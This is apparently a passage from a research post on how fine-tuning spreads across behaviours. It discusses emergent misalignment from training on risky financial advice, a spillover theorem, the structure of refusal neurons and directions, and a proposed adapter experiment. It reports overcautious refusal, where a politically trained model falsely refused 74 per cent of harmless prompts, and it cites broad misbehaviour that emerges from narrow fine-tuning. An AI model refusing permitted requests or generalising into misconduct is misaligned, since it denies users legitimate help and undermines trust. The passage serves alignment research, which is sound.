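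The general solution also altered the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions, so a small change in the weights did not mean a small change in behaviour.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrower solutions by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The largest gap in behaviour shrank as they used more test questions, so most of it was probably noise. This suggests that the general solution is hard to avoid, though the different learning rate schedules may all have led to the same solution.

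### Small changes that spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fine-tuning can change behaviour it doesn't target when training is lazy, meaning that the weights hardly move.

A model with two weights illustrates the result. Its output is the dot product of the weights and the input, and training has to raise the output for the input (1, 1) by 1. Gradient descent changes the weights by (½, ½), the shortest change that works. The output for (1, 0) then rises by ½, and the output for (4, 4) rises by 4, even though (4, 4) is further from the training example than (1, 0) is. Only inputs at right angles to the change, such as (1, −1), keep their old output.

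The theorem gives a minimum for the average squared change on other inputs. Leaving out a constant and a scaling factor, it is

(γr / σ)².

Here r is the size of the change training must make on its own examples, and σ is the greatest sensitivity of those examples' outputs to the weights. The overlap γ measures how strongly the weight changes available to training affect the other inputs, in the direction where that effect is weakest. In the two-weight model, r = 1 and σ = √2. If the other input is always (1, 0), then γ = 1/√2 and the formula gives ¼, which is the square of the actual change of ½.

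Awasthi and colleagues tested the result on linear models and small networks, including one with a single attention layer. As they increased the overlap between two groups of inputs from none to complete, the average squared change on the second group rose from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention network. Penalizing weight movement reduced it substantially, but the effect on the second group remained large when the overlap was high.

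The two-weight model shows why such a penalty may not help. The changes (0, 1) and (½, ½) both raise the output for (1, 1) by 1, but only (½, ½) also raises the output for (1, 0). Its length is 0.71, compared with 1 for (0, 1), so a preference for small changes favours the change that spreads to (1, 0). This is similar to efficient laziness, except that the overlap already exists in the pretrained model, so training doesn't have to build a shared step.

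The theorem assumes squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy. Its bound also weakens as the number of training examples grows. Awasthi and colleagues did not test refusal or measure the overlap between topics such as fraud and weapons in a language model.

### What the refusal studies measured

Refusal does spread from one topic to others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse only harmful political prompts. In the strongest version, unsafe behaviour on broader tests fell from 26 to 0.1 per cent, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 per cent. The model may therefore have learned to refuse almost anything that looked risky. Adding harmless prompts close to the intended boundary cut false refusals near that boundary from 33 to 4 per cent, while refusals of the targeted prompts fell only from 92 to 88 per cent. The right data could therefore produce a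 narrower solution, but the results do not include a comparison of the two solutions' size or stability.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed refusal in Llama 3 8B through the early stages of safety training. At each checkpoint they searched for a small set of MLP neurons that could produce refusals with all the others switched off. The sets changed gradually, with the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints falling from 98 to 78 per cent over 20 checkpoints. But separate searches at a single checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26 per cent.

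That is still far more than chance. The selected set made up 0.74 per cent of the base model's neurons, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.4 per cent. Many combinations of neurons can apparently produce refusals, which fits the earlier point that weight decay favours neither one shared unit nor several copies of it. As with optimised directions, though, the intact model may not normally rely on all of these combinations. Yu and colleagues did not test whether different topics used different sets.

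Training can also produce several refusal directions when developers aim for them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained this way kept four to six directions that each, when added, reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80 per cent. Only two or three reduced it to below 10 per cent. The results do not show whether each direction serves a different topic, or whether several directions are harder to learn than one.

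An explanation based on the wording of refusals doesn't require separate pathways to be larger or slower to learn than a shared one. Labunets proved that the stable rank of the first words used as training targets equals one divided by the share of the most common word. If 60 per cent of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7, however varied the other openings are.

### How to measure the cost for refusal

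Researchers could adapt Soligo and colleagues' method to refusal with a few changes. They could start from a base model that rarely refuses and choose eight topics, all with the same refusal. For the shared solution, they would train one rank-8 adapter on all the topics. For the separate solution, they would train eight rank-1 adapters, each on one topic with a penalty for changing the model's replies to the other seven, and then run all eight together. Both solutions would have the same number of trainable weights.

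The labels "shared" and "separate" would need checking, because a single adapter might contain eight routes, or eight adapters might all use one existing feature. If the labels are right, removing a direction fitted to fraud prompts in the middle layers should stop weapons refusals in the shared solution but not in the separate one. The shared solution should also have a penalty similar in strength to the separate one's, such as a penalty for changing replies to harmless requests. Otherwise, any difference between the two could come from the penalty.

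The researchers would then compare the solutions at the same loss on new prompts, which the emergent misalignment study did not do.

| Quantity | Measurement | Result that favours efficient laziness |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Smallest weight change that reaches a chosen loss | Shared solution is smaller |
| Stability | Rise in loss after adding noise in proportion to the weight change | Shared solution loses less |
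| Speed | Training steps needed to reach the chosen loss | Shared solution gets there sooner |
| Reversion | Further training of both solutions without penalties | Separate routes merge and the shared route does not split |

An adapter is the product of two matrices, and researchers should measure the size of the product as well as the sizes of the two matrices, because doubling one matrix and halving the other changes the sum of their squared weights without changing the model. They should also tune the learning rate separately for each solution, since a poor choice could make either one look slow to learn.

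Varying the number of topics would provide a more specific test. In the linear cost example, separate routes for K topics with identical replies cost √K times as much as a shared route. A real model won't match that figure, but the advantage of sharing should grow with the number of topics and shrink as their replies become less alike.

Researchers could repeat the measurement with harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, to test whether the advantage of a shared pathway depends on a concept of harm from pretraining. They could also train the model on the topics one after another instead of all together. If that produced separate pathways that were larger and less stable but did not merge with further training, the order of learning would have mattered more than efficiency.
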